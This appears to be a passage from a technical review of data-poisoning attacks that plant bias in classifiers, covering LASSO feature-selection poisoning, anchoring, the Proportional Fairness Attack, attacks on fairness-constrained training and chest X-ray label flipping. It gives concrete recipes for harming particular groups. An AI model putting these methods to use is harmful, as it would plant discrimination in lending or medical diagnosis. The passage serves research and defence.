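If the training data contain no column for the sensitive attribute, the attacker can make the classifier associate a proxy with the label. In the loan example, an attacker who makes people in the South district look like defaulters will mostly harm women. The effect on the gap between women and men depends on how strongly the proxy correlates with the attribute. Suppose 90% of women and 10% of men live in South, and the poisoning lowers the approval rate there by 20 percentage points. Women's approval rate then falls by 18 points and men's by 2, which widens the gap by 16 points. If 60% of women and 40% of men live there, the same attack widens the gap by only 4 points.

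With images, the attacker doesn't need to identify the proxy. The UTKFace classifier received only pixels, yet FeatureMatch could target people by race and age. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60% for one group of people aged 60 or over, from a category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern people, and by about 15% for white people aged 30 to 45. Jagielski and colleagues concluded that the network had probably learned these demographics on its own.

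A record's influence, meaning how much it would change the classifier's weights, is a better guide to which records to poison than the size of the weights themselves. A feature can have a large weight even when no single ordinary record has much influence on it. Suppose a classifier has one feature, income, coded as +1 or −1, and the label agrees with it in 900 of 1,000 records. A least-squares line through zero gives income a weight of (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. Adding one ordinary record that contradicts the pattern lowers the weight only to 799/1,001, or 0.798. If that record instead has a coded value of 10 for income, the weight drops to 790/1,100, or 0.718. The weights are still useful to an attacker because they show which features a planted association has to compete with.

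### Making a feature-selection program admit an irrelevant feature

Developers with hundreds or thousands of features often use an algorithm to select which to keep. A common choice is LASSO, which fits a linear model while penalising the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the developer drops those features. An attacker could poison the training data so that this step keeps a proxy for a sensitive attribute or drops a genuine predictor.

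Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, tested this on a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 features. They compared the 30 features with the largest absolute weights before and after poisoning. Two random sets of 30 would share about eight. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's two sets overlapped little more than that. Ridge regression, which spreads weight more evenly across features, kept more of its original 30. The researchers concluded that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but they only showed that an attacker can disrupt it. Their attack used gradients to raise the classifier's error and didn't try to get particular features selected.

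*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (2020) considers an attacker who sees the whole dataset and alters it to steer which features LASSO selects. It also finds LASSO very vulnerable.

There is a much simpler way to get one chosen feature admitted. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020), in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, add identical records with a 1 for that feature, a 0 for every other feature, and an outcome of 1. LASSO minimises

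‖Y − Xθ‖² + 2λ‖θ‖₁,

where the first term is the sum of squared prediction errors, the second penalises the weights θ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see whether LASSO will leave a feature out, multiply each record's value for the feature by the model's prediction error on that record, and add up the results. The feature stays out as long as this sum lies between −λ and λ. The current model predicts 0 for a poisoned record, so its error is 1 and each poisoned record adds 1 to the sum.

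For example, if λ is 17 and the sum is 14, three poisoned records raise it to that limit and a fourth gets the feature selected. Deng and colleagues used λ = 5.1 for a dataset of 102 men tested for prostate cancer. With that λ, a feature with a sum of zero would need only six poisoned records.

Because the recipe is the same for every feature, the attacker's knowledge of the data matters only for deciding which feature to attack. Deng and colleagues proved that this knowledge can make a large difference. For any number of poisoned records and any two success probabilities, such as 1% and 99%, there is a feature-selection problem in which LASSO very probably finds the right features on clean data, an attacker who has seen the data can change the selection with at least 99% probability, and an attacker who knows only the distribution can do so with at most 1% probability.

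The proof uses data with normally distributed features, a very large number of which are irrelevant. In any given dataset, one of these irrelevant features will nearly qualify for selection by chance. An attacker who sees the data can find that feature, but one who knows only the distribution has to guess which it is.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't show that keeping data secret always helps. In the experiments, the benefit of secrecy varied. On two gene datasets with 5,748 and 19,993 features, an attacker who saw half the data couldn't identify the most vulnerable feature. On images of handwritten digits, partial knowledge helped the attacker much more. In the PDF study, an attacker with only similar data did as well as one with the real training set, but that attacker had only 114 features to consider and didn't have to find the single most vulnerable one.

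Under the theorem, any change in the selected features also counts as a success. An attacker who wants LASSO to select sex, or a particular proxy for it, can't switch to an easier column. With access to the data, this attacker could still work out how many poisoned records to add.

### Anchoring attacks

After choosing the group and the feature, the attacker must decide which records to copy. Mehrabi and colleagues proposed anchoring, which places poisoned records next to genuine ones. The attacker picks two genuine records as targets, one from the advantaged group with the unfavourable label and one from the disadvantaged group with the favourable label. They then place poisoned records near each target, from the same group but with the opposite label. The attacker may have to adjust these records to get past an anomaly filter, as in the influence attack.

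In the six-row loan table, the targets would be record 3, the only man who defaulted, and record 4, the only woman who repaid. The attacker would add men who resemble record 3 but repaid, and women who resemble record 4 but defaulted. In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues set the distance from the target to zero, so before filtering, the poisoned records were copies of the targets with the labels changed.

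Random anchoring picks the targets at random. Non-random anchoring picks the person who has the most close neighbours with the same group and label, so that the poison affects as many similar people as possible. This may fail when the poisoning budget is small, because the poison has to outweigh those neighbours' clean records.

Anchoring is much faster than the influence attack and works with any type of classifier, but it doesn't let the attacker adjust the balance between unfairness and accuracy. Mehrabi and colleagues expect the loss of accuracy to be small on real datasets but acknowledge that it could be large.

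### The Proportional Fairness Attack

An anchoring attacker never checks whether the poison is working, so some of it may go to people whose predictions have already changed. The Proportional Fairness Attack, which Chan and Tong introduced in 2025, uses a surrogate model to avoid this waste. Its goal is a classifier that gives everyone in the advantaged group the favourable label and everyone in the disadvantaged group the unfavourable one, the outcome that their theorem guarantees for naive Bayes with unlimited poison. The attack proceeds in batches:

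1. Train the surrogate on the clean data plus any poison added so far.
2. Choose which group the next batch will come from, using the disparity margin explained below.
3. Find members of that group whom the surrogate does not yet classify by group. In the advantaged group, these are people with an unfavourable prediction, and in the disadvantaged group, people with a favourable one.
4. Copy some of these people's records at random, change the labels to match the group, and add the copies to the poison. If nobody is left to copy, invent records with random features.
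5. Repeat until the budget runs out.
6. Build many candidate datasets in this way (100 in the experiments), score each one, and keep the best.

The disparity margin is meant to show which group's records would widen the gap more. For group s, with 1 for the advantaged group and 0 for the disadvantaged, Chan and Tong calculate

M_s = P(Y = 1) P(S = s | Y = 1) − P(Y = 0) P(S = s | Y = 0),

and the disparity margin is |M₁ − M₀|. The attacker works out what the margin would be after adding the batch to each group, and picks the group that gives the higher value.

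As published, this rule can't distinguish between the groups. M₁ − M₀ equals the share of records whose label matches their group minus the share whose label doesn't. Every poisoned record has a matching label, so a batch has the same effect on the margin whichever group it comes from. With 250 clean records for each combination of group and label, adding 50 advantaged people with the favourable label gives a margin of 50/1,050, and so does adding 50 disadvantaged people with the unfavourable label. The published algorithm breaks ties by choosing the disadvantaged group. Either Chan and Tong's program calculates the margin differently, or the attack only copies records of disadvantaged people.

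The score for a candidate dataset is the percentage change in unfairness plus a weight times the percentage change in accuracy. The weight is 0.5 if accuracy rises and 1 if it falls. The score strongly favours raising unfairness over preserving accuracy, because unfairness usually starts from a low value and can therefore rise by hundreds of per cent. If unfairness rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and accuracy falls from 75% to 45%, the score is 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6. A stealthier candidate that raises unfairness from 0.2 to 0.3 without changing accuracy scores only 0.5.

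### Unfairness and accuracy across four classifiers

Chan and Tong tested the attack with gender as the sensitive attribute on naive Bayes, logistic regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a record by the labels of the records most like it. The table shows the changes from the clean classifier when the attacker added as many poisoned records as there were clean ones (ε = 1). For comparison, the last two columns show the results of random anchoring, using the most unfair of its 100 candidates.

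| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | Statistical parity difference | Equalized odds difference | Anchoring: accuracy | Anchoring: equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Naive Bayes | −0.410 | +0.273 | +0.453 | −0.065 | +0.306 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | −0.235 | +0.782 | +0.828 | −0.065 | +0.370 |
| German Credit | Decision tree | −0.215 | +0.637 | +0.765 | −0.100 | +0.214 |
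| German Credit | Nearest neighbours | −0.185 | +0.152 | +0.324 | −0.015 | −0.010 |
| Drug Consumption | Naive Bayes | −0.405 | +0.776 | +0.825 | −0.112 | +0.419 |
| Drug Consumption | Logistic regression | −0.244 | +0.787 | +0.834 | −0.145 | +0.439 |
| Drug Consumption | Decision tree | −0.205 | +0.575 | +0.729 | −0.132 | +0.113 |
| Drug Consumption | Nearest neighbours | −0.249 | +0.672 | +0.749 | −0.070 | +0.082 |
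| COMPAS | Naive Bayes | −0.419 | +0.776 | +0.775 | −0.065 | +0.373 |
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | −0.281 | +0.768 | +0.770 | −0.134 | +0.665 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | −0.306 | +0.775 | +0.775 | −0.017 | −0.036 |
| COMPAS | Nearest neighbours | −0.044 | +0.114 | +0.159 | −0.055 | +0.053 |

The attack raised the equalized odds difference more than anchoring did in all twelve settings, and the difference reached its maximum of 1 in four of them. The advantage was greatest for decision trees and nearest neighbours, where anchoring often had little effect. Gradient attacks are least suitable for these classifiers, so the result supports Chan and Tong's main argument for a method without gradients.

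Accuracy fell by between 0.185 and 0.419 in eleven of the twelve settings, so the table does not support Chan and Tong's claim of "minimal impact on accuracy". The exception was nearest neighbours on COMPAS, where the attack also affected fairness least. They acknowledge that their method generally loses the most accuracy, but elsewhere they describe the loss as comparable to that of other attacks or only slightly worse. On COMPAS with naive Bayes, the loss was more than six times as large as with anchoring.

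Much of this loss is unavoidable if the attack achieves its goal. Based on the group sizes and label rates that Chan and Tong list, a classifier that predicts the label from gender alone would be right about 62% of the time on German Credit, 59% on Drug Consumption and 51% on COMPAS. A classifier that always predicts the unfavourable label on German Credit would be right 70% of the time.

A stealthy attacker would have to stop well short of this goal and use less poison. Chan and Tong report results for smaller budgets only in graphs. At most budgets, their attack harmed fairness more than anchoring did, though against naive Bayes and logistic regression the extra unfairness generally came with more errors. The surrogate became less useful as the budget shrank, and with little poison, choosing people by their true labels worked about as well as choosing them by the surrogate's predictions.

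## Poisoning classifiers that are trained to be fair

A developer can train a classifier under a fairness constraint to try to limit bias. The training program then looks for the rule with the lowest loss among those whose gap between groups is no larger than a tolerance δ. The program measures this gap on the training data, which the attacker has altered, so it may accept a classifier that has learned a planted association. With unaltered data, the program would reject a classifier that refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men by more than δ.

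### Why small groups count for more

In ordinary training, every record has the same weight in the loss. A fairness constraint compares rates between groups, and one person changes the rate of a small group more than that of a large one. Suppose the training data contain 400 people who repaid in group A and 20 in group B, and the classifier approves 90% of each. One more refusal lowers the approval rate by 0.25 percentage points in group A and by 5 percentage points in group B.

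An attacker now adds ten records with the label "repaid" that the classifier refuses.

| | True positive rate, group A | True positive rate, group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 360/400 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% | 0 |
| Ten records added to group A | 360/410 = 87.8% | 90% | 2.2 |
| Ten records added to group B | 90% | 18/30 = 60% | 30 |

To close the 30-point gap, the program can start approving the poisoned cases in group B, which look like defaulters, or it can refuse another 120 creditworthy people in group A. The second option brings both measured rates to 60% and satisfies the constraint exactly. On clean data, the resulting classifier approves 60% of the repayers in group A and 90% of those in group B, a gap that did not exist before the attack.

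Group A suffers in this example. An attacker who wants to harm group B can instead add 20 repayers to group B whom any lender would approve. The classifier can then reach a measured rate of 90% by approving 36 of 40, even while refusing 4 of the 20 genuine repayers. The constraint doesn't cause those refusals, but it no longer prevents an association planted elsewhere in the data from causing them.

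### Adversarial sampling and labelling

Chang and colleagues tested this weakness on logistic regression trained to satisfy equalized odds. They used a method that enforces a tolerance δ of 0.1 or 0.01 during training, and Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts a trained classifier until δ is 0. Their attacker wants to raise the overall error rate, so any unfairness is a side effect.

The attacker chooses one record at a time from a pool, taking the record with the highest value of

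ε · ℓ(θ; x, y) + λ · Δ(θ, D plus εn copies of (x, y)).

The first term is the current classifier's loss on the record, multiplied by the poisoning budget. In the second, Δ is the equalized odds difference, D is the clean data and n is its size. This difference is not a sum over records, so the attacker can't calculate one record's share of it directly. The formula estimates that share as if the attacker had used the whole budget on copies of the record. The attacker then adds the selected record once, updates the classifier and repeats the search. In adversarial labelling, the pool also contains a copy of every record with its label flipped.

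With λ = 0, this becomes an existing attack on unconstrained classifiers. The most effective version on COMPAS set λ to 100ε and updated θ as if the victim had no fairness constraint. Approximating the constrained classifier at each step requires a less reliable calculation and produced a weaker attack.

The attacker added most of the poisoned records to the smallest sensitive group with the rarest label. On COMPAS, this subgroup made up 7.2% of about 2,111 clean training records, or roughly 152. At ε = 0.1, the attacker adds about 211 records, which is enough to outnumber the subgroup's clean records.

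The table shows accuracy and the equalized odds difference on clean test data at ε = 0.1. The sensitive attribute is race in COMPAS and gender in Adult. The attack used λ = 0 against the unconstrained classifiers and λ = 100ε against the others.

| Training data | No constraint | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, clean | 93.7%, 0.21 | 94.0%, 0.11 | 93.5%, 0.06 | 87.4%, 0.07 |
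| COMPAS, adversarial sampling | 87.6%, 0.26 | 80.6%, 0.29 | 73.1%, 0.37 | 71.6%, 0.53 |
| COMPAS, adversarial labelling | 84.8%, 0.28 | 77.6%, 0.28 | 71.0%, 0.39 | 70.1%, 0.55 |
| Adult, clean | 94.3%, 0.07 | 94.3%, 0.07 | 93.8%, 0.04 | 92.7%, 0.03 |
| Adult, adversarial sampling | 94.0%, 0.06 | 92.5%, 0.06 | 92.2%, 0.07 | 90.1%, 0.19 |
| Adult, adversarial labelling | 89.3%, 0.06 | 85.5%, 0.18 | 80.9%, 0.09 | 81.1%, 0.09 |

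On COMPAS, the classifiers with the strictest fairness constraints had the largest gaps. Poisoning by sampling alone, with every label correct, gave the δ = 0 classifier a gap of 0.53, twice that of the poisoned classifier with no constraint.

The unconstrained classifiers got almost all the poisoned records wrong, so they largely ignored them. Classifiers with δ = 0.01 could not ignore them, and got about 20% right at ε = 0.1 and almost 40% at ε = 0.2, while their accuracy on the clean training data fell. The larger racial group lost more accuracy than the smaller one under a fairness constraint, as group A did in the loan example, but the smaller group lost more without a constraint.

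The results on Adult are weaker and less consistent. Adversarial sampling hardly changed the gap unless δ was 0. In the two strictest classifiers, flipping labels at random produced a gap of 0.24, compared with 0.09 for the targeted labelling attack in the table. Another version of the targeted attack reached 0.34. The labelling attack reduced the accuracy of those two classifiers to about 81%, which a classifier that always gives the more common label can match. The sampling attack was also limited because the pool held only enough high-earning women for a budget of 7.7%.

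Chang and colleagues prepared the data in a way that favoured the attacker. They removed the records that a preliminary classifier fitted worst, 40% of COMPAS and 10% of Adult, from the training and test data, which raised the accuracy of logistic regression on COMPAS from 67% to 94%. They then put the removed records into the attacker's pool, where they made up 80% of the pool for COMPAS. The attacker could therefore add genuine records of a kind that the clean data no longer contained. Choosing them carefully still mattered, since adding these hard records at random produced gaps of only 0.13 and 0.15 in the two strictest COMPAS classifiers. Adversarial sampling might do considerably less damage on unfiltered data.

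### The choice of fairness measure

*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* repeated both attacks on COMPAS with a support vector machine and found much smaller gaps. At δ = 0, the equalized odds difference was 0.16 under the sampling attack, 0.14 under the labelling attack and 0.10 on clean data. These are averages of five runs, whereas Chang and colleagues averaged 100.

The paper's own attack scores each candidate by adding it once to the clean data and the poison chosen so far, without assuming that copies of it are also added. A weight lets the attacker target accuracy, fairness or both. When targeting only fairness, the sampling and labelling attacks both produced a gap of about 0.19 at δ = 0. The stealthiest version changed one yes-or-no feature in each candidate record. At δ = 0.05, it raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21 and lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.7%.

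A strict constraint protected much better against the poison when the developer chose statistical parity as the fairness measure, at least by that measure. Under the same feature-changing attack, the statistical parity difference was 0.25 at δ = 0.12, 0.16 at δ = 0.05 and 0.03 at δ = 0, which is slightly lower than the 0.05 for the same method on clean data.

### Flipping only the sensitive attribute

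An attacker can also change only the sensitive attribute, leaving the other features and the labels alone. *Breaking Fair Binary Classification with Optimal Flipping Attacks* (Jo, Sohn and Lee, 2022) works out how few changes such an attack needs. The victim picks the most accurate classifier among those that satisfy equal opportunity exactly on the training data. The classifier doesn't use the sensitive attribute as an input, so changing the attribute doesn't affect its accuracy. If the attacker changes the attribute so that the most accurate classifier of all satisfies equal opportunity on the training data, the victim will choose that classifier.

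Let p and q be the shares of all records that belong to repayers in the first group whom the target classifier refuses and approves, and let r and s be the same shares for the second group. The attacker must alter at least

|ps − qr| / max(p + r, q + s)

of the records. If the target is the only classifier with the lowest error, this amount is also enough.

The 200 loan records used earlier to explain fairness measures show how few changes an attacker may need. The classifier approved 40 of 50 repayers in group B and 54 of 60 in group A, a gap of 10 points. With counts instead of shares, the formula gives (10 × 54 − 40 × 6)/94 = 3.2, so the attacker records three of group B's refused repayers as members of group A. The measured rates become 40/47 = 85.1% for group B and 54/63 = 85.7% for group A, so changing 1.5% of the records almost closes the gap. Moving approved repayers from group A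 to group B would have the same effect but take 19 changes.

Jo and colleagues give an example with ten records. On the clean data, the fair classifier is right 50% of the time, and the best unconstrained classifier is right 70% of the time but is unfair. After an attacker changes the sensitive attribute of one record, the unfair classifier satisfies the fairness constraint.

The attacker must corrupt more data if the target classifier isn't already the most accurate. Jo and colleagues showed that there are usually infinitely many linear classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on a given distribution, so making the target look fair isn't enough to make the victim choose it. The attacker first flips labels until the target has the lowest error, then flips attributes until it looks fair. The smallest total corruption from these two steps is an upper bound on the corruption needed, and the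 formula above is still the lower bound.

Flipping attributes alone only undoes the fairness constraint, so the victim's classifier ends up with whatever bias ordinary training would have produced. An attacker can also use any of the attacks described earlier to plant an association through labels or features, then alter the group records to hide it. An auditor would need a trustworthy record of group membership to find the gap between groups. The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the whole learning procedure and can choose which records to change.

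### Attacks on fair representations

To make a classifier fair, some developers first train a network to turn each record into a fair representation, a list of numbers that keeps what is useful for prediction and discards information about the sensitive attribute. If the representation contains no information about the attribute, every classifier that uses only the representation will give positive predictions to both groups at the same rate.

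An attacker can add poisoned records that make the network keep the information instead. A natural measure of success is the mutual information between the representation R and the attribute S:

I(R; S) = Σ P(r, s) log₂ [P(r, s) / (P(r)P(s))].

The mutual information is zero when the representation reveals nothing about the attribute and, for two groups of equal size, one bit when it reveals membership completely. Maximising it is again a two-level problem.

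For example, suppose the representation is a single yes or no. If "yes" is equally common among men and women, the mutual information is 0. If 80% of men and 20% of women get "yes", it is 0.28 bits, and a classifier that uses the representation as its prediction has a statistical parity difference of 0.6. A real representation has many numbers, which makes mutual information hard to calculate. An attacker may therefore use a substitute, such as how well a simple classifier can separate the groups.

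This attack removes a protection but does not necessarily create an association between the attribute and the label, because a later classifier may not use the leaked information.

### Limits that apply to every learning method

A better training method might resist any of these attacks. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) examines how much better a method could be. It uses a model called malicious noise, in which the attacker controls each training record with probability α. The attacker knows the population, the rest of the data and the learning method, and can replace the controlled records with anything. Unlike the attacker in Jo and colleagues' work, the attacker can't choose which records to replace.

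Their proof uses two populations that the attacker can make look identical. In a lending example, most applicants are the same in both. In the first population, the few applicants from district X belong to the smaller group and repay, and the few from district Y belong to the larger group and default. In the second population, the two districts are swapped. The attacker adds the kind of applicant each district lacks until both districts contain equal numbers of both kinds. The lender can choose between two classifiers, one that approves X and refuses Y and one that does the opposite. Each is right for one population and wrong for the other, and the lender can't tell which population is real, however much data it collects.

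For a smaller group that makes up a share P₀ of the population, and a larger one with share P₁, the attacker can increase the statistical parity difference by at least

min{α / (2P₀P₁(1 − α)), 1}

compared with the best classifier available. The error rate rises by at least min{α/(1 − α), 2P₀P₁} at the same time. In another construction, the lender's classifier is as accurate as possible and the increase in unfairness is still at least min{α/(2P₀), 1}. Both results hold with a probability of at least one half. The table gives the increases for α = 1%.

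| Smaller group's share of the population | Increase in statistical parity difference | Increase when accuracy stays optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 |

The results for equal opportunity are similar, but the share of the population that belongs to the group and has the favourable label matters more than the group's size. The increase is of order α divided by that share, so a group with few recorded repayers is vulnerable even if it is fairly large.

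Konstantinov and Lampert also described learning methods whose extra error is at most of order α and whose extra unfairness is at most of order α/P₀, given enough data. One minimises a weighted sum of error and unfairness on the corrupted data. Another looks for a classifier that is close to the best in both error and unfairness. This second method requires the values of α and P₀, and its guarantee assumes that a single classifier is best for both accuracy and fairness.

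These guarantees match the limits only up to large constants. For α = 1% and P₀ = 10%, the second method's guarantee allows the statistical parity difference to increase by 1.85, although the difference can't exceed 1. The lower limits also come from unusual cases. In the construction behind the middle column of the table, the best classifier for the 10% group already has a statistical parity difference of 0.94, and the attacker raises it to 1. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it can't be used to predict how 1% poison would affect an ordinary lender's classifier.

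### What randomised classifiers change

The lender in that proof has to pick one of two fixed rules. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) allows the classifier to randomize some of its decisions. With probability 1 − p, the classifier follows an ordinary rule. Otherwise, it ignores the applicant's features and gives a positive answer with probability q. The values of p and q can differ between groups, so the classifier needs to know each applicant's group.

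They require the classifier to satisfy the fairness constraint exactly on the corrupted data, and ask how much accuracy it loses on clean data compared with the best fair classifier. They assume that at least one of the original rules is fair on clean data and that positive examples aren't too rare in any group. They also ignore errors caused by limited data.

| Fairness requirement | What must be equal across groups | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
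|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Rate of positive predictions | Order α |
| Calibration | Nothing directly, but each predicted probability must match the observed frequency in every group | Order α |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | Order √α |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | Constant |
| Predictive parity | Share of positive predictions that are correct | Constant |

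A constant loss does not shrink towards zero as α does. No method can guarantee a loss below order α against malicious noise, even with no fairness constraint. For calibration, the order-α loss depends on the learner being free to regroup its predicted probabilities after the attack.

Statistical parity does well because group size cancels out. An attacker can greatly shift a small group's measured approval rate, but correcting the shift affects few people. Across both groups, the corrections change at most 2α/(1 − α) of all decisions, or about 2% when α is 1%.

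Equal opportunity is harder to restore when the true positive rate is close to 100%. Blum and colleagues consider a group that makes up a share √α of the population, with equal numbers of positives and negatives in both groups. For α = 1%, the group is 10% of the population. The attacker adds records that look like the group's clear defaulters but have the label "repaid". These records make up about 17% of the group's recorded repayers. To restore equal opportunity, the lender can either approve the group's genuine defaulters, which makes 5% of all decisions wrong, or refuse 17% of the repayers in the larger group, which makes nearly 8% wrong.

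For equalized odds, the attacker can do more damage if the smaller group's share is no larger than α. The attacker copies every record in that group and reverses the label on each copy. No classifier can then separate the group's repayers from its defaulters, so the classifier's true and false positive rates for that group must be equal. Equalized odds requires the same rates for the larger group. If half of the larger group repay, the classifier will be wrong about half of its members. This attack works only if the smaller group is very small, whereas Chang and colleagues did serious damage on COMPAS with a smaller group that made up about 40% of the data.

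Blum and colleagues present their results as more optimistic than those of Konstantinov and Lampert, to whom they attribute a constant loss of accuracy. But in Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems the loss is of order α, so the two papers' accuracy results agree for statistical parity. The papers differ more on fairness, which Blum and colleagues require on the corrupted data and Konstantinov and Lampert measure on clean data.

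This difference can matter a great deal to the smaller group. Suppose it makes up 10% of applicants and the best fair classifier approves half of each group. The attacker replaces 1% of the records with members of the smaller group whom this classifier approves, which raises the group's measured approval rate to 54.6%. To restore parity, the randomised classifier refuses 8.4% of the group's members whom it would otherwise have approved. This changes only 0.4% of all decisions, so accuracy barely falls. But the correction introduces a bias, because on clean data the classifier now approves 45.8% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger one.

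Experiments with fair classifiers broadly fit the ranking in the table. The fair classifiers that Chang and colleagues attacked were already randomised, but this did not protect them under equalized odds. In *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, the sampling attack that targeted only accuracy lowered the accuracy of the δ = 0 classifier by 15 points under equalized odds and 7 points under statistical parity.

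A lender might still hesitate to use the remedy. Two applicants from the same group with identical records could receive different decisions, and the chance of a random refusal would depend on the applicant's group. Jo and colleagues consider only classifiers that don't take the sensitive attribute as an input, because using it to decide individual cases is disparate treatment.

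## Planted underdiagnosis in medical classifiers

Most experiments on planted bias use small tables of loans or criminal records, but hospitals often train classifiers on images. An attacker targeting these classifiers would probably aim for underdiagnosis, where the classifier predicts "no finding" for a patient who has a disease. The attacker can try to plant this in one group by relabelling some of that group's sick patients as healthy, without changing any images.

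### The chest X-ray attack

Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tried this on 26,684 chest X-rays from the RSNA Pneumonia Detection Challenge, a public dataset whose labels record whether an image shows signs of pneumonia. They targeted 17 groups, one at a time: the two sexes, five age bands, and the ten combinations of sex and age. In each group, they changed a randomly chosen 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pneumonia labels to "no finding".

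The researchers set aside 5,520 images for testing. They split the rest into about 18,500 training images and 2,700 validation images in five different ways, and trained a network on each split. They added the false labels to both the training and validation images but kept the test labels correct.

The researchers mainly measured the false negative rate, but also calculated the false omission rate, which is the share of patients classified as healthy who had pneumonia. Both rates depend on the network's cut-off. The researchers chose the cut-off with the largest difference between the true and false positive rates, but don't specify whether they calculated it on the poisoned validation images or the clean test images. The choice of images could greatly affect the results, as it did when Stanley and colleagues mislabelled mammograms.

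### Flip rates as shares of the dataset

Flipping 75% of one group's pneumonia labels can change a small share of the labels in the whole dataset. The table below gives the approximate number of training labels changed, with the percentage of all training labels in brackets. The study does not list pneumonia cases by group, so the table assumes that 22.5% of each group's images show pneumonia, roughly the rate in the whole dataset.

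| Target group | Training images | 5% flipped | 25% flipped | 75% flipped | 100% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male patients | 10,436 | 117 (0.6%) | 587 (3.2%) | 1,761 (9.5%) | 2,348 (12.7%) |
| Female patients | 8,071 | 91 (0.5%) | 454 (2.5%) | 1,362 (7.4%) | 1,816 (9.8%) |
| Aged 0–20 | 1,071 | 12 (0.1%) | 60 (0.3%) | 181 (1.0%) | 241 (1.3%) |
| Female, aged 0–20 | 433 | 5 (under 0.1%) | 24 (0.1%) | 73 (0.4%) | 97 (0.5%) |

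At a 75% flip rate, the recorded rate of pneumonia among female patients would fall from 22.5% to 5.6%, and at 100%, no female patient in the training data would be labelled as having pneumonia. Labelling mistakes could plausibly produce a 5% flip rate, but not one of 75% or 100%.

### The vulnerability measure

To compare groups, Kulkarni and colleagues subtracted the overall model's false negative rate from the group's at each flip rate r. They then fitted the curve

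y = 1/(1 + e^(−α − νr)),

where y is based on the difference and α is a constant. The slope ν is the group's vulnerability. A positive ν means that the group did worse relative to the overall model as the attacker flipped more labels, and a negative ν means that it did better.

Comparing each sex with the overall model makes one look better when the other gets worse. Suppose the network misses 20% of pneumonia cases in both sexes, and an attack on female patients raises their rate to 40% without affecting male patients. Female patients make up 41% of the test images. If pneumonia is equally common in both sexes, the overall rate rises to 28.2%. Female patients are now 11.8 points worse than the overall model and male patients are 8.2 points better, although the rate for male patients hasn't changed. When the researchers targeted female patients, ν was 3.91 for female patients and −3.91 for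 male patients. They took this as a sign of a highly selective attack, but the second number adds no information.

The two scores are exactly equal and opposite, but the differences in the example are not. The curve only takes values between 0 and 1, while a difference can be negative. So the researchers presumably converted the differences before fitting the curve, perhaps by recording only whether the group did worse than the overall model, or by stretching each group's differences to fill the range from 0 to 1. Either conversion would produce the symmetry and discard the size of the gap. A high ν means that a group's relative position worsened steadily, but it doesn't measure how many more patients the network missed.

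### Results by sex and age

The table gives ν for the false negative rate when the attacker targeted each group. It leaves out patients over 80 because the test set had only 50 images of them and the researchers considered those results unreliable. CheXpert and MIMIC are test sets from other sources.

| Target group | Share of training images | RSNA | CheXpert | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 56% | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
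| Female | 44% | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| 0–20 | 6% | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20–40 | 25% | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40–60 | 44% | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60–80 | 24% | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |
| Male, 0–20 | 3% | 3.16 | −0.06 | 1.02 |
| Female, 0–20 | 2% | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Male, 20–40 | 14% | 2.19 | 3.24 | 2.41 |
| Female, 20–40 | 11% | 1.24 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Male, 40–60 | 24% | 2.22 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
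| Female, 40–60 | 20% | 2.30 | 1.49 | 1.84 |
| Male, 60–80 | 14% | 2.17 | 2.33 | 2.36 |
| Female, 60–80 | 9% | 2.72 | 1.98 | 2.25 |

Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that female patients were more vulnerable than male patients, but this depended on the network. Male patients had the higher score with two other networks, ResNet50 (4.31 against 3.70) and InceptionV3 (5.48 against 3.46). The results by age were more consistent: with all three networks, patients aged 0–20 were the most vulnerable and those aged 40–60 the least.

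Attacks on one age band often also affect neighbouring bands. Targeting patients aged 60–80 gave ν = 2.54 for them and 1.74 for those aged 40–60. One would expect this if the network infers age from the image, because a 59-year-old looks much like a 61-year-old.

The attack on girls and young women failed. When the researchers flipped the labels of this group, ν was −0.18 for them and 1.99 for males of the same age. Flipping the males' labels instead raised ν for both groups, to 3.16 for the males and 2.45 for the females. The network may not distinguish the sexes well in children, but the sample was also small. The test set had 137 images of females in this age band, of which perhaps 30 showed pneumonia.

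Whether small groups are more vulnerable depends on the measure. The researchers tried two other versions of ν, and with both, vulnerability fell as the group's share of the training data grew (rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.89). With the version they adopted, the correlation was 0.34 and not statistically significant. They chose it because it also identified other groups that the attack affected.

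### Transfer to other hospitals

The researchers then tested the poisoned networks on 191,023 images from CheXpert and 230,711 from MIMIC, without further training. To match the RSNA labels, they counted consolidation, lung opacity and pneumonia as positive.

Attacks on either sex and on most age bands carried over to both datasets. The result for patients aged 60–80 matters because they make up 24% of the RSNA training images but about 40% of the other two datasets. A bias planted against a minority of one hospital's patients could therefore affect the largest age group at another.

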